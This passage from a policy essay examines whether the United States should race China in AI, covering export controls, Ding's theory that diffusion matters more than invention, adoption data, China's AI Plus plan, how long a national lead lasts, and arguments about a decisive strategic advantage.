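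The broad figures don't show Chinese industry growing faster after 2022, as it should have if the controls had sped it up. China's official output of integrated circuits grew 22 percent a year between 2015 and 2021, from about 109 billion to 359 billion, but only 8 percent a year over the next three years, reaching 451 billion in 2024. The later period includes a worldwide slump in 2022. Most of these chips are simple ones for cars and appliances, so the totals are a poor guide to AI processors. Revenue at Naura, China's largest maker of chip equipment, roughly tripled between 2018 and 2021 and tripled again by 2024.

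That comparison is flawed because American pressure began before 2022. Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE for a few months in 2018 and put Huawei on its export blacklist in 2019. Naura's first period of fast growth may have been a response to those shocks.

The controls probably did most to change what Chinese customers wanted. Before them, a Chinese chip designer could use TSMC and a Chinese chip plant could buy American tools, so few companies would risk a production line on an untried domestic supplier, despite Beijing's plans. The research firm IC Insights estimated that plants in China, including foreign-owned ones, made only about 16 percent of the chips the country used in 2020. Once foreign supply became unreliable, domestic toolmakers got customers who reported faults and paid for the next version, which subsidies alone had not achieved.

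Beijing might eventually have closed the market itself. Wang notes that it now restricts purchases of Nvidia chips so that laboratories will buy Chinese ones, which hurts those laboratories. Export controls have also hurt American suppliers. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and their co-authors estimated in 2024 that companies whose Chinese customers came under the controls lost about $130 billion in combined market value, which made it harder for them to fund research.

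Without US export controls, Chinese laboratories would almost certainly have more computing power today, and China's toolmakers would have fewer orders. So far, the policy has meant a weaker Chinese AI sector now and a stronger Chinese chip industry later. Whether this benefits the United States overall depends on how much the next few years of AI matter compared with the decade after them.

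## Whether leading in invention or in adoption makes a nation strong

The fourth premise is that capability at the frontier spreads through the economy of the country that has it. Political scientists who study the rise and fall of great powers disagree about whether a nation gains more from being first with a technology or from using it widely. A race to the frontier has the right target if being first matters more, but if wide use does, a country could win the race and still fall behind one that used the same inventions better.

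### Two accounts of how nations rise

The older account is leading-sector theory, which political scientists such as George Modelski and William Thompson built on Schumpeter's idea that growth comes in waves, each led by a few new industries. Firms in one country pioneer such an industry and for a time have no serious foreign competitors, so they earn very high profits on exports. The country reinvests the profits in research, other industries and its armed forces. Rivals eventually learn to make the same goods, the profits shrink, and another country can take the lead in the next group of new industries.

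Ding presents the rival theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He told The Wire China that technological change has three phases: invention, the first practical application, and diffusion. For a new medicine, the first application matters most because the firm that brings it out earns most of the money. Ding argues that for a general-purpose technology, the country that spreads it through its whole economy gains most, no matter who invented it.

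| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, while the pioneer has few competitors | Gradually, over decades |
| Where they fall | A few new, fast-growing industries | Most sectors, including old ones |
| What a country needs | Outstanding scientists, research money and secrecy | Many ordinary engineers, common standards, and close links between universities and firms |

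Ding gives most weight to what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that widen the pool of people who can work with a particular technology. His example is Yuan Wenkai, a graduate of an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong who became an expert in automation and ran a warehouse for a logistics company controlled by Alibaba. A warehouse cannot use a new kind of AI without people like Yuan, even though they will not invent it.

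The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), an essay by Ding, cites an estimate that over 90 percent of productivity improvements in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad. However, Ding accepts that the ability to invent technology and the ability to adopt it usually go together, since the pioneer has a head start in using its own invention. Theories that attribute national strength to invention and those that attribute it to adoption give different answers only about countries that are good at one and poor at the other.

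### Britain, the United States and Japan

Ding's first case is Britain, which overtook France and the Netherlands during the first industrial revolution. *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) summarises his evidence that British industrial output and productivity did not climb steeply until decades after the spinning jenny and the water frame were introduced in the 1760s. Under leading-sector theory, the gains should have come earlier, from cotton and iron. Ding attributes them to the slow spread of machinery and factories through many trades, which cheap iron made possible. Mechanics' institutes taught working people in the evenings, and trade associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs.

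Between 1870 and 1914 the United States overtook Britain, although it was far from the scientific frontier. Ding finds that American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars. The American strength was in machine tools, which cut metal so precisely that one part could replace another, so the owner of a broken rifle could buy a new part instead of a new rifle. Makers of sewing machines and bicycles adopted the same method. Germany led in chemicals and its scientists made the discoveries, but American companies applied basic chemical processes in many industries.

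Both countries also had large new industries, such as British cotton and American steel, so supporters of the older theory can cite them too. The American case is harder to interpret because the population grew from about 40 million to nearly 100 million in those years, and the country had plentiful land, coal and ore.

Japan is the case that best separates the theories. By the 1980s its firms dominated consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy, but it did not. Ding's explanation is that American offices, banks and shops took up computers much faster than Japanese ones, because the United States had trained and attracted far more software engineers. The press covered Japan's exporters far more than its small firms that still kept their accounts on paper.

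Ding also tests his theory on a wider group of countries, comparing their training of software engineers with their use of computers. This bears on whether skills help a technology spread, but his evidence that spreading a technology makes a country a great power comes only from the historical cases.

### First in invention and last in use

The Soviet Union's strengths were the opposite of nineteenth-century America's. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its output on research than any other country and produced about twice as many science doctorates as the United States. Ding cites a comparison of countries in nine fields of technology that ranked it most successful at pioneering innovations and least successful at adopting them. The CIA concluded in 1969 that no major branch of Soviet industry used technology as good, on average, as that of America or Western Europe.

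Soviet engineers were among the first to cast molten steel continuously into slabs, which saves fuel and metal compared with pouring it into separate moulds. But by the mid-1980s Soviet steelmakers made less than a fifth of their steel this way, while Japanese steelmakers made about nine-tenths.

The economist Joseph Berliner explained in the 1970s why Soviet factory managers had little reason to install new processes. Managers earned bonuses for meeting the year's output target. Installing a new process interrupted production and put the bonus at risk, and if the process worked, the planners raised the next year's target. A manager who kept the old equipment lost nothing, because no competitor could take the factory's customers.

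The Soviet Union's experience bears on the case for racing. Its leaders faced a very threatening foreign rival and responded with money, laboratories and real inventions. But its factories did not compete with one another, so the pressure on the state did not reach the people who decided whether to change how a steelworks operated.

The Soviet Union was nevertheless a superpower, and it matched the United States in nuclear weapons while its factories fell behind. Ding's theory covers economic leadership, and in testimony to a congressional commission, Ding (2023) accepted that measures of innovation may be the right measures of other kinds of influence, such as prestige. The same is probably true of weapons that a state needs only in small numbers. A government that wants AI mainly for code-breaking or cyberattacks has more reason to care about the frontier than one that wants higher wages.

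### The objections

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a round table in the journal Asia Policy, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) accept that scholars have paid too much attention to invention, but they raise several objections to Ding's theory. Daniel Drezner of Tufts University complains that it explains the past but offers little guidance for the future. He argues that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose, and that the gains take so long to arrive that no politician will plan for them. He also says the book leaves out politics, although any new technology creates winners and losers.

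Ding replies that one early sign of a general-purpose technology is the number of different fields that mention it in their patents. He adds that his theory can at least tell leaders what to avoid, such as turning away the Chinese students who add to America's supply of AI engineers. Diffusion is also harder to build political support for, because its benefits are spread among people who may not notice them, while a policy that helps one industry has a small group of beneficiaries who will lobby for it. He suggests that decentralised governments may handle this better, but he has not tested the idea.

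Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, object that Ding identifies good institutions by looking at which countries succeeded. Ding concedes that he does not specify the best arrangement, since evening lectures worked in one industrial revolution and computer science degrees in another. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to use the theory, because a minister can learn from it that the country needs many engineers but not how to get them.

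David Kang, of the University of Southern California, disputes Ding's use of Japan as a case. He argues that Japan had too few people ever to overtake the United States, whereas China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American output per head to match its total output. Ding answers that he measures power by size and efficiency together, and that in the early 1990s Japan's output per head reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total output 71 percent.

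The 85 percent and 71 percent figures cannot be on the same basis. Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, so at 85 percent of American output per person, Japan would have produced a little over 40 percent of total American output. The 71 percent probably reflects the strong yen of those years, which made Japanese output look larger in dollars. Kang's point about size therefore stands. Ding can still argue that Japan stopped catching up in productivity, which does not depend on population. But Japan's property and share prices also collapsed in the early 1990s and its banks were in trouble for years, so slow computerisation is not the only possible cause.

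Victor Seow, a historian at Harvard, asks who decides what counts as successful adoption. Governments and companies choose the measures, and systems that look complete from a distance are often patchy. Ding grants that the question is fair.

### Why the gains come late

Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not reach half until about 1920.

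In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. The first factories to use electricity mostly replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but brought few other benefits. The larger gain came when engineers gave every machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and put the factory on a single floor. But that usually meant a new building, and owners had no reason to abandon an old one that still worked. Architects, electricians and managers also had to learn the new methods. Manufacturing productivity grew by less than 1 percent a year in the first two decades of the twentieth century and by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s. David attributed about half of that acceleration to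 electricity.

The number of firms that adopt a technology can matter more than a head start, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that reorganising around a new technology lowers a firm's output by 10 percent for three years, because staff spend time redesigning their work, and then raises its output by 20 percent permanently. Country A invents the technology, and 5 percent of its firms start reorganising each year. Country B gets it two years later, but 10 percent of its firms start each year. All firms are the same size.

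| Year since B began | Change in A's output | Change in B's output |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | +0.5% | −3% |
| 5th | +2.5% | +1% |
| 7th | +4.5% | +5% |
| 10th | +7.5% | +11% |
| 13th | +10.5% | +20% |

Country B overtakes Country A in its seventh year and has gained almost twice as much by the thirteenth. But in the third year B looks like a failure, because nearly a third of its firms are reorganising and none has finished. The country that is adopting fastest can therefore have the lowest early productivity figures. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

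The example assumes that both countries have the same technology, that every firm that reorganises succeeds, and that nobody can skip the three years. The first and last assumptions may not hold for AI.

### How far AI has spread

The United States builds most of the leading models, but its firms have been slower to use them than the attention to AI suggests. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses whether they have recently used AI. Fewer than 4 percent said they had in September 2023, and about 10 percent in autumn 2025. The share reached about 18 percent by the end of 2025, but much of that jump came from a change in the question, which had begun to cover use in any business function, not only in producing goods or services.

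The consultancy McKinsey reported a much higher figure in its 2025 survey, in which 88 percent of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function. Its respondents come disproportionately from large companies, while the Census sample includes many small ones, such as restaurants and plumbers. Much of the use McKinsey found was shallow. Only about a third of the organisations had begun to extend AI across the company, and 39 percent reported any effect on operating profit, with most of those putting it below 5 percent. An earlier McKinsey survey that year found that, of the practices it examined, redesigning how work is done had the strongest link with an effect on profit, as the history of the electric motor would suggest.

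A country can lead in building frontier models without leading in AI use. Microsoft ranked the United States 24th in use at the end of 2025, with about 28 percent of working-age people using AI tools. The United Arab Emirates was first with 64 percent and Singapore second with 61 percent. Microsoft estimated these figures from its own data and adjusted them for its market share. That adjustment is rough, especially for countries such as China where people mostly use local products. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. In Denmark, which has no leading AI laboratory, 42 percent did.

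Widespread use of AI does not yet mean higher output. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI with official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3 percent of their time. In the first two years after ChatGPT, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. AI may still be at an early stage of diffusion, or it may never do much for output, and two years of data are not enough to tell which.

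### China's AI Plus plan

The Chinese government has made AI adoption an official goal. In August 2025, China's cabinet issued its AI Plus plan (State Council, 2025), which covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan aims for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan also calls for training in AI skills, support for open-source models, and national pilot bases with common platforms for using AI in industry.

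China then issued a manufacturing plan with 2027 targets of three to five general-purpose models in deep use, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical applications, according to Xinhua's *China aims for secure, reliable supply of AI core tech by 2027*.

Progress is hard to judge because Chinese sources count different things:

| Source | Date | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
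| China Daily | November 2025 | AI "penetration" in traditional manufacturing and services | 25% |
| China Daily | November 2025 | Small and medium-sized firms that have implemented AI | Under 15% |
| Industry ministry | December 2026 | Manufacturers above a size threshold that have adopted AI | Over 30% |
| State planning agency | December 2026 | AI "penetration" in key industries | Over 80% |

The 80 percent penetration figure comes from Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), which doesn't define penetration or list the industries. Two days later, the Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reported the industry ministry's figure of 30 percent, which is easier to interpret because it is a share of firms. It still leaves out manufacturers below the official threshold of 20 million yuan (about $3 million) in yearly revenue.

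Neither figure shows whether China has met its 70 percent target, which covers devices and agents rather than firms. China could meet much of that target as people replace their phones, because makers now build AI into new ones. Chinese companies shipped more than 100 million AI phones, computers and other smart devices in the first half of 2026. A factory owner with a new phone counts towards the target whether or not the factory has changed. Seow's question about whose measures count applies here, because local officials have reason to report high numbers.

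*Empowering the future*, a China Daily commentary, puts American AI adoption at 42 percent in manufacturing and 38 percent in services, well above the Chinese level. But those shares are more than twice what the Census Bureau found, so they must be based on a different definition of adoption, and the comparison with China is unreliable.

Before the plan, Ding judged that China had a "diffusion deficit". China ranked around the top ten in the world on measures of innovation, such as the reputation of its top three universities, but its average rank was in the 40s on measures of diffusion, such as links between universities and industry. In 2020 and 2021, only 29 Chinese universities had a researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 in the United States.

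Some of this evidence is out of date. Ding cited slow adoption of industrial robots as one sign of the deficit, but by 2023 China had about 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers and the United States had 295, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The university count dates from before ChatGPT, when a firm that wanted AI usually needed a specialist to build it. Staff can now instruct a language model in ordinary Chinese, though connecting it to a factory's machines still takes engineers. Ding's other explanation, that firms in poorer provinces have less money to spend on software, still applies.

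Ding has also said that Chinese leaders drew the wrong lesson from past industrial revolutions and concentrated on research. AI Plus is closer to his advice. He would probably like its open-source models and training better than its national targets, because he thinks central planners choose technologies that soon go out of date. He notes that an AI policy written a few years before ChatGPT might have centred on image recognition.

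### Whether racing speeds up adoption

Some strategists accept Ding's argument but still describe AI competition as a race. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) calls it a marathon in which the greatest benefits go to countries that bring AI into classrooms, factories and start-ups. The current race's effect on adoption therefore matters.

Rivalry between AI developers helps most by lowering prices. The price cuts described earlier, by DeepSeek, OpenAI and the Chinese internet companies, made models affordable for almost any firm. But the model is often a small part of the cost of using AI. If a hospital spends $1 on model fees for every $9 it spends on preparing records, training staff and checking results, a free model would cut its total cost by only a tenth.

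Rivalry among the firms that use AI may matter more. Ding told The Wire China that diffusion slows when a few strong firms dominate a market, because those firms have less reason to change. A bank that expects its competitor to answer loan applications in an hour has a reason to reorganise that the Soviet steelworks lacked. Rivalry between states could add to this pressure, as Milner and Solstad's results on adoption suggest, if governments respond by helping ordinary firms.

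So far most American effort, including chip export restrictions, fast permits for data centres and the largest investments, has gone to advancing the frontier rather than to adoption. The laboratories also compete with hospitals, manufacturers and universities for engineers, and they can pay far more. Other employers lose little when a few hundred top researchers join the laboratories, because those researchers would not have spent their careers installing software in small factories. The loss of university teachers described earlier is more serious, since each one might have trained hundreds of ordinary engineers. Ding considers the workforce programmes in the CHIPS Act a useful long-term investment if the government carries them out in full.

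Rapid progress in frontier AI can delay adoption. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that buyers put off a purchase when they expect a better version soon. A manufacturer that spends a year building its quality checks around one model may find that the next model needs a different design or makes the work unnecessary. Waiting is sensible for each manufacturer, but if many wait, the country's manufacturers learn to use AI more slowly.

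Competition among AI developers and among the firms that use AI speeds up adoption by lowering prices and making firms fear losing customers. Competition between governments speeds up adoption only if they spend on skills and ordinary firms, and the American government has focused mostly on frontier AI.

### If AI does the research

In Ding's historical cases, people had to improve and install the technologies, for example by designing better dynamos and rewiring factories. AI may be able to do both kinds of work, which is the most important reason to doubt that the old pattern will hold.

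If AI systems did the research on AI, the leader could use its better systems to improve them faster still. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, argued in 2025 that much depends on how quickly research becomes harder. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research speeds up in proportion to the systems' efficiency. If efficiency quadruples each time the total research ever done doubles, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next takes about 8.5 months and the one after that 6. If efficiency rises by only 41 percent each time, the second doubling takes 24 months and the third 48. Progress holds a steady pace if efficiency exactly doubles each time total research doubles. Eth and Davidson thought that the limited evidence, from fields such as image recognition, put AI near or above that threshold.

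The two-country example shows how this would affect Ding's argument. Suppose A keeps its improved systems to itself, so that a firm in A gains 40 percent from reorganising while a firm in B still gains 20. In B's tenth year, A's output is up 16.5 percent instead of 7.5, compared with 11 percent for B, even though only half as many firms adopt in A each year. A lead at the frontier would then outweigh faster adoption, but only if rivals could not soon obtain systems as good as A's.

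In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported an early, small example of AI improving AI. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, had cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent. AI laboratories have since handed much more of their programming to AI. Sceptics reply that researchers must also run experiments, which need chips, and that a thousand AI researchers sharing one cluster will spend much of their time waiting for it.

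In the round table, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI, by replacing workers at an increasing rate, could become the main cause of its own diffusion. Ding's reply does not address this question. An AI agent that could study a firm's records, write the software to connect itself to them and train the staff would do the work of the engineers whom Ding considers essential. Countries with few such engineers would then gain most, and China's shortage of them would matter less. Access to the agents and to the chips that run them would be scarce instead, and the frontier countries could sell or withhold it.

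Even such an agent would not remove every delay. A hospital would still have to satisfy its regulator and insurers, and a manufacturer would have to decide whether to scrap a working building. If a laboratory's AI designed a better battery in 2030, somebody would have to mass-produce it, and most of the world's battery factories are in China.

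## How long a national lead in AI lasts

A country with the best AI systems has an advantage over a country that adopts AI faster only until its rivals have equally good systems. The fifth premise is that this lead lasts long enough to be useful, so the country that raced keeps the gains.

### Gains that outlast the lead

Suppose countries A and B each produce goods worth 100 a year. A develops an AI system that raises its output by 10 percent, and B copies the system a year later.

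| | Before | A alone has the system | B has copied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's output | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| B's output | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| A's advantage over B | 0% | 10% | 0% |

A keeps its extra output after B catches up, which is an absolute gain, but loses its 10 percent advantage over B, a relative gain, after a year. If the system costs A 4 a year, A is still 6 a year better off, though B probably does better because copying is cheaper.

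The result changes if the figures measure military strength. If the race raises both armies from 100 to 110, both countries have paid for greater capability, but their relative power is unchanged.

A short lead can still have lasting effects. During its one-year lead, A could win foreign customers who would find it expensive to switch later, or repair weaknesses in its computer networks before B could exploit them. The value of a lead therefore depends on both how long it lasts and what its holder can do in that time.

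### How AI capability travels

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI. Laboratories with far less computing power keep up partly by using what others have already worked out.

Some of this knowledge is public, because researchers publish papers and code. Rivals can also work backwards from a result. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, since laboratories put more effort into a method once somebody has shown it works. A small academic team working from limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

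Researchers who change jobs take their general knowledge with them, even if contracts protect particular secrets. In 2022, 47 percent of top AI researchers had a first degree from China, according to Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). But most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. The United States may therefore gain more knowledge through hiring than it loses, unless it drives researchers out, as it did the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen.

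A laboratory can also put millions of questions to a rival's model and train its own model on the answers, a method loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, and about 4 billion can be enough to pass on much of a model's reasoning ability. But small copies lose more on hard tests. On a set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 97 percent and its smallest copy 84 percent, while on a harder competition exam they scored 80 and 29 percent. A developer can prevent this kind of copying by keeping its best models for itself or for selected customers.

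Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone can then run or alter a copy, and the developer cannot recall it. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. An American firm that saves money by using one gains from China's progress, but the American laboratory it would otherwise have paid loses a customer. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models. Epoch warns that such rankings mislead, because most Claude users do not go through OpenRouter.

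Falling costs let more countries and firms use capabilities that were recently expensive. According to figures Abiri cites, the price of running a model of fixed ability fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match a frontier model's performance within a year.

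A rival country could acquire a model all at once by stealing it. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe a five-level scale of computer security on which only the highest level would protect a company from a determined, well-resourced state. They say experts generally put AI companies at the second or third level.

Epoch doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. The leading laboratories copy too, and a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Epoch tentatively guesses that training on a rival's outputs makes the gap several times smaller but doesn't close it.

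### The measured lag

Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures the lag as the time since the leaders first reached the followers' current score. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar comparison for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

| Followers and leaders | What the tests cover | Period or date | Lag | Source |
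|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American | General ability | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed | General ability | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed | Cyber | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight behind closed | Cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. Epoch's longer figure for October comes from different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened again.

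Comparing open and closed models is only a rough way to compare China and the United States, because Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, and Google and OpenAI have published the weights of some of theirs.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. Epoch's average lag of four months in 2026 corresponded to a gap of eight points on its index. GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5 by about the same amount, and OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart. SemiAnalysis argues that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading laboratory introduces a new kind of model, such as one that reasons step by step, and narrowing once the others work out how to build one. If so, the measured lag depends on the date of the test.

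AISI warns that its results cover only cyber skills. Its simulated networks had no human defenders, and it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not tune them for the tests. The results do not show whether open models will match the large gain that closed models made in April 2026. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 beat the best open model from AISI's comparison, but a joint British and American evaluation found it far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, The Decoder reports.

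All these lags are measured between release dates, so they leave out models that a laboratory uses internally before release. They also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. Based on the shares of world computing power given earlier, the United States could run about seven times as many copies of the same model as China.

### What giving up rules buys

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the short lag to argue against dropping safety rules to stay ahead, a policy he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says this policy makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more to security than hasty deployment takes away.

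Against the first assumption, he points out that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular leaderboard fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times China's computing capacity and received $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. If rivals soon have the same dangerous capabilities, he argues, a country that drops its safeguards accepts permanent risks in return for a temporary benefit.

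Abiri's figures understate the gap. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, but any gap must shrink as both models approach full marks. The Chinese lag on Epoch's index never fell below four months. That is still a short lead, so Epoch's data support his objection to the first assumption.

He accepts that dropping the rules might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its infrastructure, set the dominant standards or make a breakthrough in defence. In cybersecurity, even a few months may matter. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. In October Epoch reported that an open-weight Chinese model,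 GLM-5.3, could turn published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the repairs. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

A power company that repairs its systems while its country leads in AI keeps the benefit after the lead ends. A company gains nothing from the lead if it has no access to the best models or postpones the repairs. The American lead in cyber tools is therefore worth more if the government helps ordinary organisations use those tools.

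Opponents of rules for AI developers have to show that dropping them would lengthen the lead by a useful amount. Suppose every American developer had to test a model for one more month before releasing it. A six-month lead would fall to five months and stay there, because every later release would also come one month late. The loss would probably be less than a month, since followers who learn from released models would have to wait as well. A rule that slowed the research itself would shorten the lead more, by an amount that depends on how followers make progress.

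### A model of catching up

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates the follower's progress into two parts. Its own research moves it forward at a speed a, and copying closes a share δ of the gap G each month:

follower's speed = a + δG

If the leader stops, the follower draws level after

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the follower is six months behind, is keeping pace, and owes 80 percent of its progress to copying. If we call the gap 1, the follower moves 1/6 a month, of which a is 0.033 and δG is 0.133. If it kept that speed after the leader stopped, it would catch up in six months. But there is less to copy as the gap closes, so it slows towards its own research speed and needs about 12 months.

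If the leader changes speed and the follower's a and δ stay fixed, the same formulas imply that the gap settles where the follower again moves as fast as the leader.

| Leader's new speed | Gap after it settles | Months a leader could then stop and stay ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.38 | 6.9 |
| 10 percent slower | 0.88 | 11.3 |
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 12.1 |
| 10 percent faster | 1.13 | 12.8 |
| Double | 2.25 | 17.3 |

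Heavy copying makes a lead hard to extend and hard to lose. In this example, rules that slow American research by a tenth take less than a month off the time the leader could stop research and stay ahead, which supports Abiri. If the follower instead copied nothing and matched the leader's speed through its own research, a leader that slowed by a tenth would lose its lead after five years, and one that sped up by a tenth would move further ahead every year.

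Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying. Gan's main estimate is 81 percent. It relies on a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a follower four to eight months behind would need about a year to catch a leader that had stopped. In the simple version of the model, a four-month lag implies that 94 percent of the follower's progress comes from copying, and an eight-month lag implies 58 percent. Epoch and AISI have measured lags, but the one-year catch-up time is a guess because no leader has ever stopped.

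Gan also uses the model to compare two ways of lengthening a lead. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, cutting the follower's own research by a tenth, as chip controls might, adds about 0.6 months to the lead. Cutting its copying by a tenth, through better security at American laboratories, adds about the same. Gan does not estimate what either would cost.

### The argument for a decisive lead

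A short lag would be less reassuring if a few months ahead were enough to win permanently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for such a position in 2014. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum break the case for racing towards it into four assumptions:

1. It is technically possible to build AGI, or something similarly powerful, soon.
2. Whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
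3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other actor is racing to AGI or is likely to.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, stated the second assumption in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*: "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage." He thought the free world's survival was at stake. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, from the same year, Dario Amodei recommended that a coalition of democracies gain "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". That strengthens the first assumption, but he concluded that companies and governments should coordinate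 to control the pace.

The second assumption has drawn the most objections. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI may improve through many small steps, none of them decisive. A country whose AI was at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29. Military strength may also depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which factories take time to build. A country falling behind could steal the leader's model, sabotage its data centres or attack them with missiles.

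In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz distinguishes whether a decisive AI could exist from whether the United States could build one in time to justify the effort. He doubts the second, because even much stronger states often fail to impose their will on others, as the United States did in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. These cases are less relevant if the aim is only to disable a rival's nuclear weapons, which does not require governing its people. But a state that missed a few warheads could still lose several cities.

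On the fourth assumption, Mateusz argues much the same about China as Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose warning of a self-made race is described in the first section. The evidence is uncertain because a government might hide that it aims for world domination.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a different objection in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, but argue that the prospect of this advantage makes racing for it more dangerous. Because states know about the advantage, one that expected to lose would have a strong reason to attack before its rival finished. The race would also tempt both sides to cut corners on safety, and the winning government might hold so much power that it endangered the democracy it had set out to protect.

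The danger may still not be enough to make a country hold back. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration, each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races, while a country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If both race, advocates of racing would give each country 2, but the two philosophers lower this to 1 because of the added risks. Racing still gives a country a higher payoff whatever its rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Their case against racing therefore also depends on their claim that cooperation and deterrence can change what the rival does. They are unsure what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race.

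### If progress speeds up

A rival can stay the same number of months behind the leader while the difference in ability grows. Gan's full model, which is a scenario rather than a forecast, begins when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get there. Because better systems do faster research, it makes the first half of that progress in 15 months and the second half in three. A rival still six months behind at the end would be where the leader was in month 12, less than halfway. Small steps could then add up to the kind of gap that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think might be decisive.

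Epoch also thinks laboratories with the most computing power may pull ahead by running more copies of the best AI on their own research. In April 2026 it judged the effect "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". If a leader also kept its best models private, rivals could no longer train on those models' outputs.

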